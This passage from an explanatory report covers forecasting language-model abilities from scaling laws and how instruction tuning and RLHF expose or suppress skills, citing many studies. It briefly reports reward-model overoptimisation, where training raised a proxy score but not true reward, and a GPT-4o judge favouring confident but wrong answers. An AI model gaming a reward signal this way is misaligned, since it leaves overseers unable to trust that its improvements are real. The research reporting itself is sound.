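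The general mechanisms probably carry over to large models. These models also use attention, and many of the tasks people give them need several skills at once. The evidence on induction heads extends to models with 13 billion parameters.

The thresholds don't carry over to larger models. In the Qwen experiment, a split between seeds at 0.5 billion parameters disappeared at 1.5 billion, and all ten of the larger Pythia models learned to repeat a sequence. Two large models with different seeds would probably agree on easy skills and differ, if at all, on skills they can barely learn. Nobody has tested this by training a frontier model many times, and the cost makes it unlikely that anyone will soon.

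## Can developers foresee what the next model will be able to do?

Developers can usually forecast a planned model's loss, and sometimes its score on an existing test. They have been much worse at predicting which new abilities it will have. This is a practical problem because they have to decide how much to spend and which safety tests to prepare before the model exists.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that predictable loss makes investing in larger models less risky, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to anticipate what will happen after release. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. In one of their examples, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, but the model with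 280 billion scored 60%. In another, the share of programs written by Google's models that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when model size doubled, though it had barely changed over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

### From compute to loss to score

To get from a scaling law to a test score, developers also need to know how the score depends on the loss, so they often work in two steps:

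1. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the losses, and extend it to the planned model's compute.
2. They fit a second curve to the losses and scores of existing models, and use it to convert the forecast loss into a score.

The second curve is usually S-shaped, because scores start at the level of guessing and can't go above 100%. Suppose that on a test with four options the curve is

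score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(ℓ − 1)))

where ℓ is the loss on the correct answers. If the developers forecast a loss of 1.0, they will expect a score of 62.5%. If the loss turns out to be 0.9, the model will score 80%. The same error of 0.1 would change the score by less than one point if the loss were 1.4 instead of 1.5. Errors in the loss therefore matter most where the score is rising fastest. If every small model is still on the flat part of the curve, the developers also have almost nothing to tell them where the rise begins, as with the loss threshold on MMLU.

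The first step can fail too. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the two most influential scaling laws for language models contradicted each other. A 2020 study concluded that parameters should grow much faster than training data, while a 2022 study concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed the 2020 study trained their models on too little text. Other researchers later traced the disagreement to experimental details, such as which parameters to count and how to adjust the training settings for small models.

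### GPT-4's coding score

The best-known successful forecasts are OpenAI's for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal program code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training started, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate.

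OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. This time it skipped the loss and fitted a formula directly to the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α / C^k

Here C is compute, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose a model with a thousandth of the planned compute has a value of 2 on the left side, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of e^(−2), or 14%. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that value by 0.7, the planned model will have a value of 0.69 and a typical pass rate of 50%.

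Averaging the logarithms of the success rates makes rare successes count. Going from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to once in 100 raises the average as much as going from once in ten to every time.

OpenAI says it based these predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered them before GPT-4's training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report's graph shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

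The method works only for problems that every small model can solve at least once, given enough attempts. OpenAI was predicting how quickly an existing skill would become reliable. The formula has no data to extrapolate from for problems that no small model ever solves, and those are the problems on which a larger model could show a new ability.

The same report describes a task, called "hindsight neglect", on which extrapolation would have failed. It came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model must say whether somebody was right to take a bet. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5 is a bad bet even if the person wins. But in the prompt's solved examples, the good bets win and the bad bets lose, so a model can easily pick up the wrong rule and judge bets by their outcome.

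GPT-4 reversed the trend on this task, which earlier models had got worse at as they grew. A forecaster would have expected it to do worse still. A plausible explanation is that slightly better models are better at picking up the misleading rule, and only a much better model calculates the odds. But this explanation came after the result, and OpenAI couldn't have used it to predict at what size the trend would turn.

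### Llama 3 and a science test

Meta used the full two-step method for Llama 3, its family of openly released models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) presents the results for ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations, measured their loss on the correct answers, and extended the trend to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the flagship model. It then converted loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to the small models and the older Llama 2 models. The forecast was slightly lower than the flagship's actual accuracy.

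The first step covered a 3,800-fold increase in compute. The second covered a much smaller increase, because the largest Llama 2 model had already used about a fiftieth of the flagship's compute. ARC Challenge scores were also easy to forecast by then. The flagship's chat version got 96.9% right, and near the top of an S-shaped curve, an error in the predicted loss hardly changes the predicted score. Meta showed the forecast for this test only, which is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a harder one.

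Meta's choice of model size shows how errors grow when developers extrapolate from small training runs to much larger ones. In Meta's small runs, the best number of training tokens was proportional to compute to the power 0.53. With an exponent of 0.54 and the same constant, the recommended number of tokens at the flagship's compute would have been 80% higher. Meta also found that the loss of large models changes little if the balance between size and data is slightly wrong. But when a test score is on the steep part of its curve, a small error in extrapolation can change the predicted score a lot.

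### When the loss doesn't predict the score

Researchers had less success with the same science test, ARC Challenge, in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), where they tried to extrapolate the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model over the course of its training. Forecasts from the ordinary loss had a typical error of 13 percentage points with an exponential curve and 7 with an S-shaped curve. The researchers reduced the error to 2 points with a proxy metric, a different measure of the model's predictions chosen because it followed the test score more closely.

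Multiple-choice tests are especially hard to forecast, as Schaeffer and other colleagues explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). The loss on the correct answer depends only on that answer's probability, but whether the model gets the question right also depends on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.3 on two questions, for a loss of 1.20 nats on each. It gets the first question right if it gives the wrong options 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, but gets the second wrong if it gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1.

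A smooth measure of progress isn't enough to predict the score, because researchers would also have to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change as models grow.

Lourie and colleagues found in 2025 that scores improved predictably with scale on as few as 39% of tasks. On the others, scores may jump, fall as models grow, or fall and then recover. The successful forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3 are therefore not representative of how well developers could predict scores on a randomly chosen test.

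### Using fine-tuning to look ahead

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues looked for early signs of an ability in small models that still score no better than guessing, by training them further on examples of the task. After this fine-tuning, models can start to succeed at a higher pre-training loss, so weaker models can do the task. Researchers can measure an improvement that they would otherwise see only in larger models.

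The method assumes a bent curve like the one Du and colleagues proposed:

score = B + A × max(0, E − L)

L is the pre-training loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the score begins to rise, and A is how fast the score rises. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on different amounts of data and fitted an "emergence law" relating E to the amount of data. They then extended this law to very small amounts of data to approximate putting a few examples in the prompt.

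For example, suppose models begin to succeed at a loss of 2.6 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 2.5 after 1,000 and at 2.4 after 100. Each tenfold reduction in data lowers the threshold by 0.1, so a researcher might expect a model with no fine-tuning and a few examples in its prompt to begin succeeding at around 2.3. A scaling law then gives the compute needed to reach that loss.

In some cases, Snell and colleagues could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. OpenAI's coding forecast covered a thousandfold increase, but this problem was harder because the small models showed no sign of the ability without fine-tuning. The method also requires good training examples for the task, which don't exist if nobody has written down how to do it or thought of it as a task.

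### Learning from models that already exist

Another approach, observational scaling laws, doesn't require training a new series of models. In 2024, Ruan and others collected benchmark scores from roughly a hundred public models and looked for a few underlying quantities that explain most of the differences between them. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that combines scores that tend to rise and fall together. For instance, if models that do well on exam questions also tend to do well on school mathematics and programming, one number can summarise much of their performance on all three.

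Researchers use these summary numbers in place of the loss. They fit a curve relating general capability to the score on a more complex task, then extend it to predict a stronger model's score. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, this makes reasoning and agentic behaviour (taking a series of actions towards a goal) predictable.

With a hundred models instead of five or six, researchers get far more points along the curve. They can also compare model families that differ in how efficiently they turn compute into skill. But they don't control how developers trained these models. A developer who trains heavily on one kind of benchmark can raise that score without raising the others, and relationships found among older models may not hold for models trained with a new method. The approach also needs scores on the task being predicted, though these can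 come from other people's models.

### How small can the experiments be?

All these forecasts would take less compute if researchers could use very small models, but scaling laws fitted to models below about 100 million parameters have a reputation for being unreliable. Lourie and Cho's 2026 study attributes much of the unreliability to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.

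One study fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the results on models with up to 268 million. With only four combinations of settings tried at each size, no scaling law was visible. Sixteen combinations were still too few to estimate one reliably, 64 gave a clear but imprecise law, and an accurate law required 256. Small models are harder to tune. Only 7.9% of the sampled settings came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

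So very small models do follow a regular pattern, but a careless experiment will miss it. Distant forecasts remain risky even when researchers find the pattern, because small errors compound as they extend the curve. Lourie and colleagues recommend using small models mainly to learn how the effects of design choices change with scale. They tested this on where to place a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers in its vectors in a stable range. Their small experiments favoured placing these layers before attention and the feed-forward block as models grow, a conclusion the field had taken years to reach.

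They also limit this advice to changes in the model and expect experiments on training data to need different techniques. For example, when Meta added school mathematics problems at the end of pre-training, Llama 3's score on GSM8K rose by 24.0% at 8 billion parameters, but the difference was negligible at 405 billion. A developer who had tested only the small model would have greatly overestimated the value of that data for the large one.

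Lourie and colleagues rely on another result from 2025, which they call the perplexity–capability correspondence. Models trained on the same data that reach the same loss have the same abilities, even if their architectures or tokenizers differ. Developers can use this to compare two designs, since the one with the lower loss should be more capable, but not to predict which abilities a model will have at a loss that no model has reached.

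### Three kinds of surprise

Each forecasting method starts from a task that somebody has chosen and can score. But a new model can surprise its developers in three ways:

1. It succeeds at a known task earlier than they expected.
2. It has an ability that nobody thought to test.
3. It has an ability that their test covers, but their prompt or training method doesn't bring out.

Forecasting methods apply only to early success at a known task, such as two-digit addition or hindsight neglect. They don't always predict this success, but researchers can at least extrapolate a score and check the forecast afterwards.

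Developers have no earlier results from which to extrapolate an ability they haven't tested. Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research, said that the company discovered unplanned abilities such as speaking Italian while it was training GPT-3. After the release, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that the model could also build websites in JavaScript. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes Amodei's conclusion that a company has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of a model's abilities. More recently, Anthropic says it saw the leap in Claude Mythos Preview's security skills only when it tested the model.

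Ganguli and colleagues chose a task that developers wouldn't normally test, to show that a harmful ability can develop without anyone noticing. They gave language models records of more than 7,000 defendants in Florida and asked them to predict who would reoffend. They did not want anyone to use a model for this. A developer could accurately predict a model's scores on every standard benchmark and still not know it had this ability.

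OpenAI's own measurements show how far a good record of the loss can get a forecaster. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal figures for log-perplexity, which is another name for the next-token loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives these values on the company's internal code and links them to abilities:

| Loss | Model or stage | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
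|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A later model | "Groundbreaking results" on open mathematical problems |

Pachocki assigned the abilities to these losses afterwards, and writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that they would appear there. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. So many different abilities would confirm this loose forecast that it gives developers little help in deciding what to test.

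The numbers are also hard to interpret because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable loss if that minimum is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.3. And even if mathematics improved as loss fell across a series of models, the lower loss may not have caused all of the improvement, since OpenAI was also changing the later training.

The later training is especially important for abilities that nobody has brought out yet. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A change of tokenizer may have distorted the comparison, and OpenAI acknowledges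 that the evaluation dataset is small. But OpenAI also lists as a limit of the metric that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity.

A forecast can therefore be accurate for the prompt researchers used and still badly underestimate the model. Adding one sentence to the prompt more than doubled PaLM's score on MultiArith, so even an exact forecast of its score without that sentence, extrapolated from smaller models, would have missed most of what it could already do on that test. Fine-tuning a model on a task can expose some of these abilities, but only if researchers already suspect the task is worth trying.

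## What does instruction tuning bring out, and what does it suppress?

Base models often need a carefully chosen prompt before they use an ability they have. Instruction tuning and RLHF make many of these abilities available to anyone who asks. This training uses very little data compared with pre-training, so it is unlikely to produce most of a chat model's abilities, but it can improve a particular skill when developers supply many examples of it. It also makes a model's answers less varied and more overconfident.

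### FLAN: instructions for unfamiliar tasks

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tested whether a base model could learn to follow instructions for tasks it had not practised. They started with a Google base model with 137 billion parameters and 62 existing datasets, such as collections of translations and film reviews. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turned its examples into instructions, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". They grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and left the cluster they were testing out of the tuning, so a model tested on translation had not been tuned on any translation datasets.

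The tuned model, FLAN, received only an instruction, with no solved examples. With the best wording for each dataset, it beat GPT-3 without examples on 20 of 25 datasets, and on ten of them it also beat GPT-3 with examples. GPT-3 is a different base model, so comparing FLAN with its own base model shows the effect of tuning more clearly. On several kinds of task, FLAN without examples roughly matched or beat its base model with examples, so tuning had largely replaced the examples in the prompt.

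FLAN gained little on tasks that already looked like ordinary text. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of them phrased as sentences to complete, it beat its base model on only three. This would make sense if tuning mainly helps a model recognise what the user wants, because a half-finished sentence already makes that clear. When Wei and colleagues tuned the model on the same inputs and outputs but left out the instructions, it did much worse on new tasks.

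Instruction tuning improved performance on new tasks in the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but reduced it in those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that the tuning tasks might have used up the small models' capacity. OpenAI soon got good results from a much smaller model with different data, so this is not a general size limit.

FLAN's instruction tuning took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens. Its pre-training text contained 2.49 trillion tokens, roughly 10,000 times as many.

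### InstructGPT: a small tuned model against a large base model

Most of FLAN's datasets had answers that a program could check. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted something else. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of their requests, and classification and question answering only about 18%. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned GPT-3 on requests of this kind in three steps:

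1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another dataset of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the models. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings.
3. The tuned model then wrote responses to 31,000 customer prompts, and reinforcement learning made those with a high reward more probable.

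The reward model converts a difference in reward into a probability that people will prefer one response to another:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If response A has a reward one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time.

Contractors preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to get it to follow instructions. A good prompt therefore provided some of the benefit of tuning.

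GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task, so this result doesn't mean the small model was more capable. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked what a variable in a short program was for, GPT-3 listed multiple-choice options, though it answered the question in about half of its other attempts.

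Instruction tuning did more than get models to attempt the task. When a response was supposed to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The tuned models also followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, though over 96% of the tuning data was in English and very little of it was code.

Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, and the reinforcement learning took 60. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.) Pre-training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the two steps together used less than 2% as much.

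### How RLHF reweights a base model's answers

If training only maximised the average reward, the best possible model would give the highest-scoring response every time. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the responses that the new model writes. β sets how much the penalty counts. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that this objective has an exact solution:

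new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results add up to 1 only after rescaling. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The starting model has usually had some supervised tuning, but the formula works the same way for a base model.

Suppose a base model gives a good answer 2% of the time, that this answer earns one reward point more than all the others, and that β is 0.2. The exponential multiplies the good answer's weight by e⁵, or 148:

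0.02 × 148 / (0.02 × 148 + 0.98) = 0.75

The probability of the good answer rises from 2% to about 75%. With the other answers' reward set to zero, the objective is now 0.27. Giving the good answer every time would earn more reward, but the larger penalty would reduce the objective to 0.22.

An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, because the formula only multiplies the original probability. Language models give almost every possible text some probability, but it may be tiny. If the good answer started at one in a million, a one-point advantage would raise it to only 0.015%. A three-point advantage would raise it to 77%, so in theory even very rare answers can become common. But reinforcement learning can reward an answer only after the model has written it, and a model would probably never write a one-in-a-million answer during a run of InstructGPT's size.

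*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the same solution in reverse. If tuning multiplies a response's probability by some factor, then β times the logarithm of that factor acts as its reward, so the method needs no separate reward model. In the example, this gives 0.73 for the good answer and −0.27 for the others, which recovers the one-point difference.

### Why real training departs from the formula

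The formula treats each answer to each prompt as a separate number that training can raise or lower. A transformer uses the same weights for all prompts, so making an answer to one prompt more likely also changes the probabilities of answers to others. Korbak and colleagues also note that no setting of the network's weights may be able to produce the ideal distribution. Training is then a search for the closest distribution the network can produce.

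InstructGPT's ability to follow French instructions is probably a benefit of these shared weights. But after reinforcement learning, its scores fell on several public tests, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by continuing to train on some pre-training text during reinforcement learning, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

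Making the penalty stronger instead led the model to earn much less reward, and its performance on SQuAD and DROP still didn't fully recover. This is probably because the penalty applied only to responses to customers' prompts, so it didn't directly prevent changes in how the model answered a reading test.

The penalty may also matter less than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes experiments by Gao and others in which an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score at the same distance from the starting model, but did not raise the true reward that the score was supposed to estimate. Stopping the training early worked about as well as the penalty.

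### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026), on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. The tuned model gave competitive answers to a wide range of prompts. The researchers acknowledged that it was less robust than commercial models, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often led to a weak answer.

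*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), by Lin and others, compared base and tuned models token by token. At most positions in a response, both ranked the same token first. The researchers then gave the base models a fixed prompt with examples of good responses, without changing their weights. This method, which they call URIAL, significantly narrowed the gap between the base models and their tuned versions.

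Agreement on most tokens is weaker evidence than it looks. Most tokens in a worked mathematics solution are routine words and symbols that follow from what came before. A model can match all of them and still choose the wrong method at the one point where it matters. URIAL is better evidence because the base model has to write the whole response itself.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues trained models on responses alone, with the instructions removed, and the models still learned to follow instructions. Models tuned only on a narrow task, such as writing poetry, also followed other instructions, such as requests for recipes. The base models must already have contained much of the link between instructions and responses, so the tuning data didn't have to teach it.

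Hewitt and colleagues also wrote a very simple language model by hand, using a few rules, and multiplied its next-token probabilities by those of a pre-trained model. The combination followed instructions, although nobody had tuned the pre-trained model. The hypothesis is therefore well supported for instruction following, but these experiments are much weaker evidence about difficult skills such as mathematics.

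### More examples, fewer reasoning errors

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested those skills with models from the Llama and Mistral families. They fine-tuned base models on between 100 and 10,000 examples of a task, as far as each dataset allowed. Accuracy rose roughly as a power law, D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 1.8, as long as accuracy stayed well below 100%.

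The researchers then sorted the Llama-3 models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and calculation errors kept falling with more examples.

Another experiment compared a model trained on 1,000 of LIMA's general chat examples with one trained on 1,000 examples of the task itself. The researchers measured accuracy on the GSM8K word problems and on questions that require combining two facts. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, choose the better of the two models' responses or call a tie.

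| Tuning data for Llama-3 8B | GSM8K: correct (%) | GSM8K: judged better (%) | Two-fact questions: correct (%) | Two-fact questions: judged better (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 14.7 | 84.4 | 21 | 20 |
| The task itself | 46.5 | 0.24 | 36 | 57 |

On the mathematics problems, the judge nearly always favoured the model that was wrong more often. Much of the early support for the superficial alignment hypothesis came from comparisons like this, in which a person or a model picks the better response. The judge can favour a response for its helpful manner and miss its errors.

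*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande and others, reached a similar conclusion about open models tuned to imitate ChatGPT. The models improved in style and in following instructions, but not in factual accuracy, programming or problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing the remaining gap with ChatGPT, and the researchers concluded that improving the base model was a better way to close it than imitation. Together with the task-specific results, this suggests that training on a broad set of good answers mostly teaches their style, though training heavily on one task can improve performance on it.

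Raghavendra and colleagues also separated format from reasoning, using 100 news events that happened after the model's training text ended. For each event they wrote a question that required one further fact, such as who the father of the year's most-streamed singer was. With the event in its prompt, the base model answered 34% of these questions correctly. It answered 48% after tuning on LIMA's chat examples and 71% after tuning on other multi-step questions. If chat tuning teaches only format, format explains 14 of the 37 percentage points gained by tuning on multi-step questions.

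The further gain might still come from an ability the base model already had. To show that tuning created the ability, researchers would have to measure the base model's best performance, with solved examples in the prompt and many attempts per question. The study mostly compares different amounts of tuning, but it does show that tuning on a few general chat examples doesn't bring out everything a model could do.

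### How much information does tuning add?

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that people on both sides have used words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" without defining them. They propose measuring how much information one must add to a model to make it do a task. Let C(T, δ) be the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, and let C(T, δ | θ) be the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also use a model with weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is

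I = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

The superficial alignment hypothesis can be restated as the claim that many tasks require a very long program if it is written from scratch, but only a short one if it can use a pre-trained model.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on the shortest length. The researchers counted everything a program needs to adapt the model, including tuning examples, changed weights or a prompt, but not standard software libraries.

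Three models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters were tested on mathematics, translation and following instructions. For some of these tasks, programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of 25,000 words of plain text, were enough for strong performance. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, nearly 100,000 times as much.

The researchers also compared checkpoints from different stages of training. Models with only pre-training could reach their best performance, but they typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the developers' full post-training, much shorter programs achieved the same performance. This helps explain why Raghavendra and colleagues saw steady gains from more examples, since pre-training can make a skill reachable but still leave a lot of work to reach it.

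However, a short program doesn't prove that the ability was already in the model. The rules of a new board game fit on one page and add little information, but a model that has never encountered the game can't play it properly without them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how short a program can be and still add an ability. This is related to whether the ability was latent, but it isn't the same thing. They also decline to say how short the program must be for tuning to count as superficial.

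### Is it in-context learning?

Lu and others (2024) argued that in-context learning explains most of the abilities that people had called emergent, and that instruction tuning just makes it easier to use. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) build on this claim in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They describe base models that can solve logic puzzles, such as working out the order of five books on a shelf, only when the prompt includes solved examples, while tuned models can solve them without examples. On this account, examples direct a base model to the relevant part of what it learned in pre-training, and tuning lets an instruction do the same.

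In-context learning can extend to tasks that are not in the training text. Bonial and colleagues prompted the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 with "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". It answered 12, following the pattern of adding 1 to the correct sum.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes another result that supports the link. Elhady and others continued training a model on text in a new language. When the text changed abruptly, the model's in-context learning collapsed almost entirely within the first 2,000 steps. The model learned to predict the new language well enough, but without in-context learning it didn't develop the abilities researchers expected.

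Base models need something in the prompt that makes the task clear. Examples are usually the most reliable way to provide it, but base models don't need them for every task beyond ordinary text prediction. The base model PaLM, for instance, solved far more word problems with just "Let's think step by step" in its prompt.

Even then, the abilities are still emergent in the broad sense, because in-context learning is an unplanned product of next-token training. But the explanation leaves fewer separate abilities for tuning to bring out. If one general mechanism handles many tasks, training a model to respond to instructions on some tasks should help on others, as it did with FLAN.

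### Confidence and variety

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right (*Are You Sure You're Sure?*, 2026). For example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability should be correct. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 found that the base model was well calibrated on MMLU exam questions and that calibration got worse after post-training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) treats this as a general drawback of tuning, which makes models overconfident.

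The two kinds of training favor different probabilities. Suppose that on a certain type of question, one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%. The next-token loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If training instead gives one point for each right answer, the model gets the most reward by always choosing the likelier one. With the KL penalty at β = 0.2, the ideal probability for that answer is 80%, so the model becomes overconfident even though the reward was perfectly accurate.

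*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* also offers a remedy that takes little compute. Blending a tuned model's weights with those of its base model partly restored calibration, and some blends were also more accurate. Because the blend includes the base model's weights, the result doesn't show whether the tuned model still had the lost information.

The reweighting formula also predicts a loss of variety. Suppose two responses are equally likely at first, and people prefer one of them 60% of the time. That preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41. With β = 0.2, training raises the preferred response's probability to 88%, so the model gives it much more often than people prefer it.

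Measurements made with different methods show that instruction tuning reduces the variety of a model's output. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites an estimate by Yang and Holtzman that a base model has about 12 plausible next steps at each point in a text, and a tuned model about 1.2. Over ten steps, the base model would have about 62 billion possible continuations and the tuned model about six.

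*The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from both the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, then grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's answers fell into 9.3 groups on average and the tuned model's into 3.6. Grouping by wording probably exaggerates the difference, because two answers can say the same thing in different words. Variety also isn't always useful. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), the base version of Llama-3-8B gave 3.15 times as many distinct kinds of response as the tuned version, but the tuned version scored 5.95 times higher on quality, as measured by a reward model.

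### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks call for unpredictable output. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1 with four tuned versions. One was Meta's chat model, Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu, an open recipe that uses supervised tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and, in its full version, reinforcement learning.

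They first asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models chose the numbers fairly evenly. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, as people do, and were roughly ten times further from an even spread. The base models also chose 7 more often than any other number, so tuning seems to have exaggerated a bias from pre-training.

The models then played rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game with seven locations. The opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities and always played the best reply to its most likely move. The table gives the win percentage minus the loss percentage for the models with 70 billion parameters.

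| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The version with only supervised tuning stayed closest to the base model in both games. This fits the idea that training on preferences or rewards causes much of the narrowing, though supervised tuning clearly contributes.

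In the last test, people judged four-line poems on four everyday topics. The base model wrote the poem rated most original on every topic, but never the one rated most pleasant. The test was small, with five poems per model on each topic. The judges' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), so training on such preferences would push a model towards pleasant, conventional verse.

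### Lost abilities and hidden ones

A lower score after tuning can mean that training has damaged an ability, or that the model no longer uses it by default. Researchers can test which is true by changing the prompt, drawing more samples or retraining the model briefly. If the ability comes back with far less effort than it took to learn, most of it was still there.

Chess is the best-known puzzle of this kind. In September 2023, people noticed that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model for continuing text, played chess far better than the company's chat models, including newer ones. Instruction tuning as such can't have destroyed the chat models' skill, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had been through it too.

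In 2024 the blogger Dynomight tested several other explanations by having models play against the chess engine Stockfish on a weak setting. Open base models also played badly, which suggests that a lack of chat tuning isn't enough to make a model play well and that OpenAI's training text probably included more or better chess games. Dynomight then asked OpenAI's chat models to write out all the moves so far before choosing the next one, and they played much better. Solved examples in the prompt and a little fine-tuning also helped.

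The chat models had therefore kept at least some of their chess skill. The result doesn't show that they kept all of it, and outsiders can't test the base models behind them. Writing out the game may have improved their play because it recreates the kind of record found in the training text, which a chat request does not.

Writing harmful text is a simpler example of an ability that tuning hides. InstructGPT's output was less toxic than GPT-3's when Ouyang and colleagues asked for respectful responses, but much more toxic when they explicitly asked for toxic text. Tuning had made InstructGPT better at doing what the prompt asked, but had not removed its ability to write offensive text.

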